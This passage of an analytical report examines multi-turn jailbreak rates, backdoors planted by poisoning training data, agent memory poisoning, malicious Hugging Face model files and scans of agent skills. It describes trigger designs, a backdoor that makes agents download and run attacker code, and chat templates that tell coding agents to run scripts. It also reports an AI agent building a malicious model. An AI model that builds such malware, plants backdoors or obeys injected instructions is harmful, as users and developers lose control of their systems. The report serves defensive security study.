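How much an 11% rate should worry a company depends on what the attacker wanted and how many attempts the company allows. Conley and Chang report that multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time when the subject was murder, 48.00% for branded content and 3.70% for bomb threats. Each rate is based on 54 to 75 attacks across all 15 models, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts for violent subjects. The ASR counts mishandling a brand name the same as helping to plan a killing. Conley and Chang caution that their rates don't measure actual harm or estimate how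 often attacks succeed in the real world.

### Comparing the two studies

The average multi-turn ASR of the 15 closed models is 27.5%, against 64.21% for the eight open-weight models. The studies can't establish that closed models are more than twice as safe, because their methods and the ages of the models differ. The single-turn prompt sets differ in size and selection. Chang and colleagues identify their attacker and judge as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Conley and Chang reused success labels from an existing Cisco dataset without rechecking them, and refer to Cisco's general methodology for the mix of automated and human review. The closed models are also newer than the open-weight models, which include Mistral Large-2, almost two years old by May 2026.

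A closed model may also run behind filters that the tester can't see. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced Cisco's public ranking of models, acknowledge that some cloud providers apply filters nobody can turn off, and that a score may then reflect the model and the filter together. This makes no difference to customers, who get the filter too, but it matters a great deal for claims about how well developers train their models.

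In its announcement, Cisco nevertheless combined the studies into a stronger claim, calling multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". Both studies support a modest version of this claim, since no model in either had a multi-turn rate of zero. If "structural" means that models generally become more vulnerable over a conversation, the three Amazon models are counterexamples. If it means that every model shares the same weakness, that would not easily explain why the rates range from 8% to 93%.

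### Why refusals weaken over a conversation

The simplest explanation is that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. If one message succeeds with probability *p*, and each new message is an independent attempt, then the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The single-turn rates from the 2025 study can stand in for *p*, and its five to ten turns for *n*:

| Model | Expected from 5 to 10 independent attempts | Measured multi-turn ASR |
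|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 71% to 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 60% to 84% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% to 74% | 86% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63% to 86% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 28% to 48% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32% to 54% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 28% to 48% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 56% to 81% | 26% |

Repetition alone would produce about the rate Cisco measured for three models, and would come within about six points of it for three others (Mistral Large-2, Llama and Phi-4). The only large differences were for Qwen3-32B, which did much worse than calculated, and Gemma, which did much better.

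The calculation makes this explanation look stronger than it is, though. The opening messages of a Crescendo attack are harmless and can't succeed. Attempts are also far from independent, since a model that has refused a request will probably refuse a similarly worded one. Data from a public contest illustrate the second point. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI-testing company Gray Swan, counts 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people, or 2.8% per message. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded at least once. Only 26% of the participants ever did, so skill and the choice of target evidently matter more than persistence.

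Repetition therefore probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it. To help settle the question, Chang and colleagues propose sending the same single prompts three and five times and measuring how far the success rate rises.

A second explanation is that the attacker learns from each answer. An attacker who sees why a model refused can address that objection in the next message. Research from outside Cisco is consistent with this. Conley and Chang cite a study by Singhania and colleagues in which models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one, and an automated attacker called GALA whose success rate exceeded 90% within five turns. In the study by Nasr and others, defenses that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. But an attacker who adapts usually also makes more attempts, so the effect of learning is hard to separate from that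 of repetition.

Spreading a request over a conversation may also hide its purpose, because a model may judge each message mostly by itself, as in the example of the employee who moves gradually from business letters to fraud. But the strategies that depend on this did not work best in the 2025 study, as they should have if it were the main mechanism. Averaged over the eight models, information decomposition succeeded 65.4% of the time and Crescendo 63.7%, while refusal reframe, which mainly means trying again after a refusal, reached 65.1%. All five strategies were within about four points of each other. In the 2026 study, Crescendo was the least successful of the five at 20.04% and role-play the most successful at 29.89%, although role-play had come last in 2025. The choice of model made a far larger difference than the choice of strategy in both years. Within any one strategy, the most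 and least vulnerable closed models were at least 79 points apart.

Chang and colleagues emphasize training. They inferred from developers' technical documents that some developers teach models to keep refusing throughout a conversation, while others release capable models and leave safety to the companies that deploy them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in their documents, according to the study, and multi-turn attacks succeeded against their models about 80% of the time or more. Meta told developers that they were "in the driver seat" on safety, and multi-turn attacks succeeded against its model 87.02% of the time.

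Gemma, the best performer, is a weak example for this theory. Chang and colleagues credit its low multi-turn rate to Google's focus on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends. But its single-turn rate was above average, and strong safety training should have lowered that too. Gemma was also much smaller than the other models, with one billion parameters against 20 billion for OpenAI's, 32 billion for Alibaba's and 70 billion for Meta's. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as help. Chang and colleagues recommend testing different sizes from the same family, which would show whether size explains Gemma's low multi-turn rate.

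Google's results in the later study are even harder to explain by each company's priorities. Gemma had the smallest gap of the open-weight models, while Gemini 3 Pro had the largest of the closed ones. Training surely matters, but a company's public statements about safety are a poor measure of it.

The Grok result suggests one more mechanism. A model that reasons before answering can look back over the conversation and consider what the user is trying to obtain. That would explain why reasoning cut the multi-turn rate by half and the single-turn rate by only 30%. Cisco did not examine what the model wrote while reasoning, so this is a guess.

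### Results for models of late 2026

OpenAI and Google have released several generations of models since the ones in Cisco's studies. Gray Swan tests new models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. That rate combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
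|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a Gray Swan contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, people attacked 24 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are far below the 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro and even the 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Some of the difference is probably progress, but there is no way to calculate how much. Gray Swan covers only two subjects, both of which developers guard with special care, whereas the attack goals in Cisco's tests included many milder ones.

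The differences between developers have persisted. The research organization FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July two of the four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, withstood the attacks, while breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found success rates of 98% to 100% against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. One jailbreak that worked had been public since the previous DeepSeek model and needed no changes, so an attacker who had it would not need to spread the attack over a conversation.

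Also in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. The headline gives a success rate of up to 88%, but this may not be a rate for questions about biological weapons, because it matches the highest rate in the May study, which covered all subjects.

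Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard weights resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks equally. Sambamoorthy and colleagues explain that it rates a combined score of 85% or more as excellent, 70% to 84% as good, 50% to 69% as fair and anything lower as poor. Based on the May results, GPT-5.4 would score about 86% and be rated excellent, despite the ninefold increase that Conley and Chang warn about. Gemini 3 Pro would score 54% and be rated fair, although nearly three quarters of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. The multi-turn score alone is a better guide for a buyer worried about persistent attackers.

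Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced in November that Cisco would use a far more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo in its attack tests. A better attacking model should find weaknesses that an older one missed, so attack success rates in Cisco's tests could rise even if the models under attack have improved.

Neither Cisco study measured how often the models refused harmless requests, so a useless model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for AI models that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index includes a test of common adversarial techniques, and the firm plans to add more sophisticated ones in later versions.

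## Controlled experiments: poisoned training data and poisoned memory

Poisoned training data compromises a model before anyone uses it, unlike the attacks in Cisco's tests, which target a finished model. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's report states that 250 poisoned documents can implant a backdoor without changing the model's general performance. The number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The backdoor in that study only made models write gibberish. Other researchers tried to plant a dangerous backdoor in 2026 and found that 250 documents had no effect.

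### Planting the backdoor

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly and colleagues added poisoned documents to the text used in this stage, called pretraining. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable whenever they read the site.

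The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. To separate the effects of text quantity and model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

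To test a model, the researchers let it continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)).

A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

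With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's graphs, the final increase is about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. A hundred documents were not enough for any of them. Without the trigger, the models' text stayed coherent, which supports the statement about unchanged performance. The researchers ran their benchmark tests on an existing model, Pythia, with a different backdoor, rather than on these models. Its scores stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

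### Why a fixed number mattered

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing 420,000 by the total number of training tokens gives the poisoned share. To find how many documents the attacker would have needed under the earlier assumption, divide 0.1% of the training tokens by 1,680.

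| Model size | Training text | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't protect a large model. It may even help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that somebody could tamper with. An attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage would need more documents as the training set grew. Poisoning 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens, for example, would take about six million documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that large models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text.

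They found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one, the trigger made Pythia switch from English to German, and its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which developers adapt a trained model. In that experiment, the trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to its success.

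For language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, with *n* examples in total and β of them poisoned:

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact number is unreliable.

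A separate team, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about fine-tuning in *SilentCall* (September 2026). They trained an agent in 161 runs and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share, but that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. No single number suffices for every backdoor, partly because the choice of examples also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% for the same number of poisoned fine-tuning examples, depending on which ones the attacker used.

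Some summaries overstate the evidence. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, said that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models.

### From gibberish to dangerous commands

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training.

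In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a much more harmful attack, in which an agent that operates a computer through typed commands would download and run a program from an attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

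The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, and in 50.9% of individual tries. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

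The test requests probably explain part of this difference. The requests with file paths asked for help setting up software, where downloading a program is a natural step. The researchers excluded such requests from the tests with the rare string and from their trigger-free controls. The poison was necessary, since clean models never produced the command, but it is less clear whether the file path would work as well in an unrelated request.

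The style of the documents also made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between the two in ordinary prose, for example in a change log or a forum answer. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, imitated conversations reached 3.2%, against 92.7% for prose. Ordinary prose is also harder to spot when filtering training data.

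The 0.1% share corresponds to about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With 250 documents and the file-path trigger, the success rate was zero at all three sizes. For the largest model, Hu and colleagues tested no amounts in between, so the minimum could be far below half a million. They tested more amounts with the rare string. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries:

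| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These results do not settle whether a fixed number of documents is enough for a backdoor of this kind. With 50,000 documents, the middle model was about 26 times as vulnerable as the largest, and five times as vulnerable as it was with 500,000. Much of this variation may be due to chance. The first three rows come from single training runs, in which the two smaller models also had less clean text. The last row averages three runs, in which the middle model's rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

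At the 0.1% share, attacks with poison written in prose succeeded more often on larger models, for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable, but a trend across models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is a weak basis for predictions about models many times larger.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic training of this kind. They ran a simplified test on the models that switched to German, training them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to nearly zero in Pythia.

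The test favored the defender because the extra training directly opposed the planted behavior. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples so precisely. Training Pythia further on ordinary clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor survived later training. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 30.2% of the time after pretraining, 92.0% after the model learned from example conversations, 91.3% after training on preferred answers and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. The rate was probably lower after pretraining because the model could not yet respond properly in the format that agents use. The same paper cites the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues concluded that their own backdoors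 did not.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the malicious command, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

### Getting documents into the training data

Writing 250 documents is easy, but Anthropic argues that getting them into a developer's training data is the harder part. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. Anthropic concludes that its results help defenders more than attackers.

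Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. An attacker can poison such a dataset by buying expired addresses on the list and putting new material there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one collection of 400 million images this way would cost about $60.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, investigated public comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted their comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They then applied the steps a developer would use to extract and filter the text. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that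 an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated tools. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 times, but would have to get past logins and moderators.

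These 250 pages would contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish documents. The comments were also readable questions and answers. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

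False claims may therefore be easier to get into a model than nonsense. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favored one company over a competitor, and the models shifted toward the favored company. Instruction training then removed much of that shift, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is the opposite of the trend for malicious commands, so larger models are not more vulnerable to every kind of poisoning.

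### How a planted memory comes back

According to TechCentral.ie, Cisco expects hackers to turn to a model's memory, the text an AI system stores after training, as AI companies get better at detecting prompt injection. Its example was "vector embedding attacks", in which hackers tamper with the databases where AI systems keep new information.

This kind of memory is separate from the model's parameters. A language model does not by itself retain a conversation after it ends, but the software around it can save notes and documents, find the relevant ones later and add them to the text the model receives. The software often finds them with a vector database, which can match texts by meaning even if they share no words.

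When the software saves a note, a separate model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the entries closest to it. A common measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The software compares two embeddings by multiplying their matching numbers, adding the results and dividing the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about paying a supplier becomes (0.8, 0.6), a note about the supplier's bank account (0.6, 0.8) and a note about office holidays (−0.6, 0.8). The question's similarity is 0.96 to the account note and 0 to the holiday note, so the software retrieves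 the account note.

At the imaginary company with the invoice agent, an outsider could send an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. If the agent saves this as a note, it will probably retrieve the note weeks later, when an employee asks it to pay that supplier. The note will then look like the company's own record. The attacker needs to guess well what employees will ask, but doesn't need access to the database.

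*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three steps. The system must save the attacker's information, retrieve it for a later question and then act on it. Many systems summarize what they save, so the attacker's meaning has to survive the summary. The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances at each step, so a high rate for one step can be misleading. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for instance, "attack success rate" covers only the first step, and a second rate measures how often the saved entries influence a later session. If the two rates were 80% and 50%, the whole attack would succeed 40% of the time.

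### Experiments on stored memory

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how the later question affects whether the system retrieves the planted entry. The system retrieved it 90% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, when the question was related to the attacker's goal, and 3% to 8% of the time when it was unrelated. The low rate for unrelated questions limits the damage, but it also makes the entry harder to notice, because it rarely appears when people use the system for other things. The victim's question works much like a backdoor trigger. In the same experiment, entries meant to make an agent take an action were harder to plant than entries meant to change how a model answers.

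An attacker may need to plant only a few entries. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The attack targeted a system that looks up documents before it answers, and the attacker had to choose the questions in advance.

Another attack, MINJA, planted entries in an agent's memory just by sending it ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that more than 95% of attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and that the full attack worked more than 70% of the time on most datasets. It also notes that the tests mostly used idealized conditions, so the rates may be lower in a working system whose memory already holds many legitimate entries.

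These results partly support Cisco's forecast. Attackers have a reason to target memory, since one successful message can affect many later sessions. But memory attacks often still rely on prompt injection, with the planted text arriving through an email or web page that the agent reads. Better detection at that point would stop some of them. It would be less useful against a plausible false statement with no suspicious instruction, such as a new bank account number. MINJA's entries got past existing filters for this reason.

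All of these rates come from researchers attacking test systems. They are good evidence that such attacks can work, but not that criminals were using them. Cisco presented memory attacks as a prediction.

A company that finds a poisoned memory can delete the entry and check what the agent did with it. Removing poison from pretraining data is much harder, and Graf and colleagues warn that it may require retraining the model from scratch.

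## Scans and compromises of public model, tool and package repositories

An attacker can reach many companies by putting ordinary malicious code in something they download, such as a model file, an MCP server, an agent skill or a software library. This is more direct than poisoning a model's training data, which takes patience and luck. Researchers scan public repositories for such code and have flagged far more items than anyone has shown to be malicious. Confirmed compromises are much rarer, but the largest one of 2026 reached far more organizations than the malicious email connector that Cisco described.

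### How loading a model can run code

Many developers have saved their models' parameters in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a small program, and Python rebuilds the stored object by running its instructions in order. These instructions can load a value, build a list from several values, or find a function by name and call it with certain arguments.

Function calls are a normal part of this, because Python needs them to rebuild some objects, such as tables of numbers. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and Python will also call one that runs a system command. The command then runs with the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

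*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly available models used pickle in 2023. It cites another study that found monthly downloads from pickle repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

The usual defense is a scanner that reads the instructions without executing them and looks for suspicious function calls. Hugging Face runs several and shows their warnings next to the files. But if a scanner interprets an unusual file differently from Python, it may miss a suspicious call that Python then executes. *PickleFuzzer* searches for such differences automatically.

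Safer formats leave out the instructions. A file in safetensors, the best known of these formats, starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. This removes one way to attack the machine, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor, and a model repository usually holds other files.

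An attacker used those other files in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security company JFrog discovered a fake version of a Llama model. Its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code. Loading the model with the option that permits code from the repository would have run this code before the software read any weights (the model's parameters).

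An AI agent had built the fake model. The code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed its keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Another attack that month used GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), one account published two models with a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software never reads. The account also changed the templates so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program.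 A second account published three models whose templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed a common phrase.

A command in a model's reply does nothing until a person or an agent runs it, so these templates were most dangerous to people who let an agent execute commands. A check for code that runs during loading would not have addressed the attack, because the harmful commands appeared later, in the model's replies.

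### What scans of Hugging Face have found

*DITTO* (2026) examined recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 10,125 files whose names suggested they might use pickle. The site's scanner had valid results for 8,859 of them:

- 5,840 were labeled "safe".
- 2,998 were labeled "caution".
- 21 were labeled "unsafe".

The researchers checked the remaining files themselves and counted 9,544 pickle files in total across 929 repositories, 9.3% of those examined. That share is far below the 80% estimated for 2023. The samples differ too much to measure a decline, but the figures are consistent with a move to other formats among new models.

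About a third of the scanned files were labeled "caution" and only 0.24% "unsafe". It would be misleading to combine the two and say that a third of pickle models are suspect, because "caution" means only that a user should look more closely. Even the 21 "unsafe" files were flagged by a scanner, not confirmed as attacks.

A much larger scan found only five malicious repositories, the GGUF models described above. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a researcher called Root0ne, of the Malspark project, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The malicious ones made up one in about 655,000 repositories, or one in 45,000 of those that contained GGUF files.

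The count of five is a minimum. The one-day scan took place two days after Hugging Face removed the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported, so it missed an attack from the same week. A file scan also can't detect a backdoor in a model's parameters, because it can't distinguish wrong values from correct ones. Still, the result suggests that malicious files of recognizable kinds were very rare among public models.

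Malspark's headline figure of more than 2,400 "victims" is based on 2,428 downloads, and the number of infected computers was probably much lower. The first account's two models made up 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before November 26 received the remote-control program without the template that would start it. Some downloads may also have been automatic.

### Why a model's history is hard to prove

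In the passage that IT Brew quoted, Cisco wrote that most model repositories give no assurance of who developed a model, which data influenced it or "even its country of origin". Chang said that sites such as Hugging Face should check what they can, and that companies downloading from them also have a responsibility.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. If the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, users can verify that the file came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. A signature can also show who made a claim about the training documents, but it can't prove the claim, because nobody can work out from the finished parameters which documents were used.

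A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover converted copies. Developers often compress a model by rounding its parameters, which is called quantization. A parameter of 0.8137 might become 0.8, and after billions of such changes the model behaves much as before but has an entirely different hash. The person who made the smaller copy can sign it, but to check that it came from the original model, a user would have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results.

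Merging loses more information. In its simplest form, it averages the parameters of two models, so 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other become 0.6. Many other pairs of numbers have the same average, so nobody can recover the original models from the result alone. If one of them had a backdoor, the merged model might keep it in a weaker form, with no record of where it came from. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can compare two models for signs of a common origin, but two models can share an origin even if someone tampered with one of them.

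According to its name, the most downloaded of Malspark's five models was a GGUF conversion of a version of Alibaba's Qwen that someone had altered to remove its refusals. A user would have had to trust Alibaba, whoever removed the refusals, whoever converted the result and the unknown account that uploaded it. Removing refusals and converting models are both common and legitimate, so this history would not have looked suspicious.

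Cisco is therefore right that most models lack a verifiable history. Attackers could exploit this weakness, and it makes investigations harder, but it isn't evidence that they have altered many models.

### The scan behind "over a quarter" of agent skills

The claim that over a quarter of more than 30,000 agent skills had a vulnerability comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills, the researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which required a security review. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose source repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. Only 11.5% of these contained scripts, and the rest were written instructions.

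The researchers' tool, SkillScan, worked in three stages:

1. A rule-based scanner searched the instructions and scripts for patterns such as reading password files or sending data to an outside address.
2. LLM Guard, an open-source set of filters, looked for hidden text, exposed passwords and attempts to manipulate a model.
3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the 12,847 skills flagged in either of the first two stages and decided which were vulnerable.

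The final count was 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. The rule-based scanner alone had flagged 90% of the candidates, and the first two stages overlapped on only 128 skills. Liu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the tools complement each other, but it also means the result depends heavily on one set of rules. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed problems, so they required more confidence from Claude to clear a skill the scanner had flagged than to confirm the finding.

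To test SkillScan, two security researchers examined 200 other skills without seeing its results. They initially disagreed about 34, often because the same code could be a normal function or an attack, and settled these with a third researcher. They judged 63 of the 200 vulnerable. SkillScan found 52 of those 63, a recall of 82.5%. It also wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, so 52 of the 60 skills it flagged were vulnerable, a precision of 86.7%.

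These errors almost cancel out. If *s* is the true share of vulnerable skills, the tool should flag

0.825*s* + 0.058(1 − *s*)

of all skills, where 0.058 is the rate of false alarms (8 out of 137). Setting this equal to 0.261 gives *s* ≈ 0.26. Liu and colleagues allow for variation between runs and give a range of 23% to 30%.

The quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the researchers set out to count. But they used "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless programming and any pattern that could enable harm, and they state that the tool can't reliably tell these apart. In a closer analysis of 1,218 skills, the most common problem was a script that relied on outside software without specifying a version. This is poor practice because an attacker could later publish a malicious version, but many honest programmers do it.

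Liu and colleagues also found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills, or about 1,600, a figure that comes closer to measuring attacks. They chose the patterns for this class in advance and did not judge the purpose of each skill. One pattern is downloading a script from the internet and running it, which ordinary installation programs often do. The 5.2% is therefore better read as the share of skills that deserve a careful look. It could also leave out attacks, because the 7,353 skills with deleted repositories may have included malicious ones that someone had already caught.

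The study also describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. With an overall rate of 26.1%, it corresponds to vulnerabilities in about 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of the others, a ratio of roughly 1.7.

*SkillProbe* (2026) reports that a follow-up study checked the behavior of 98,380 skills and confirmed two types of attacker, one that steals data and one that takes control of agents. This is better evidence of malicious skills than a count of risky patterns. *Context Matters* (2026) collected 238,180 unique skills and found that many marketplaces link to the same GitHub repositories instead of hosting the skills themselves. It also demonstrated how attackers could hijack skills listed in two of the marketplaces. A skill that passes a scan can therefore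 have different contents or a different owner by the time somebody installs it.

### Why a flagged share can far exceed the malicious share

SkillScan's precision was high partly because the problems it looked for were common. Suppose a scanner for malicious skills had the same error rates, finding 82.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 5.84% of harmless ones. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, only 10 of them malicious, it would flag about 8 malicious skills and 583 harmless ones.

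| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 583 | 591 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,407 | 9,409 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The scanner flags 5.9% of the skills, although only 0.1% are malicious. Reporting the flagged share as the malicious share would overstate the problem 59-fold, and an inspector would have to examine about 74 flagged skills to find each malicious one. Even if the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, 100 of every 108 flagged skills would be harmless.

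If a quarter of the skills were malicious, the same scanner would flag 2,063 malicious skills and 438 harmless ones, and 82% of its warnings would be correct. Precision measured where problems are common therefore doesn't apply where they are rare.

### Scans of MCP servers

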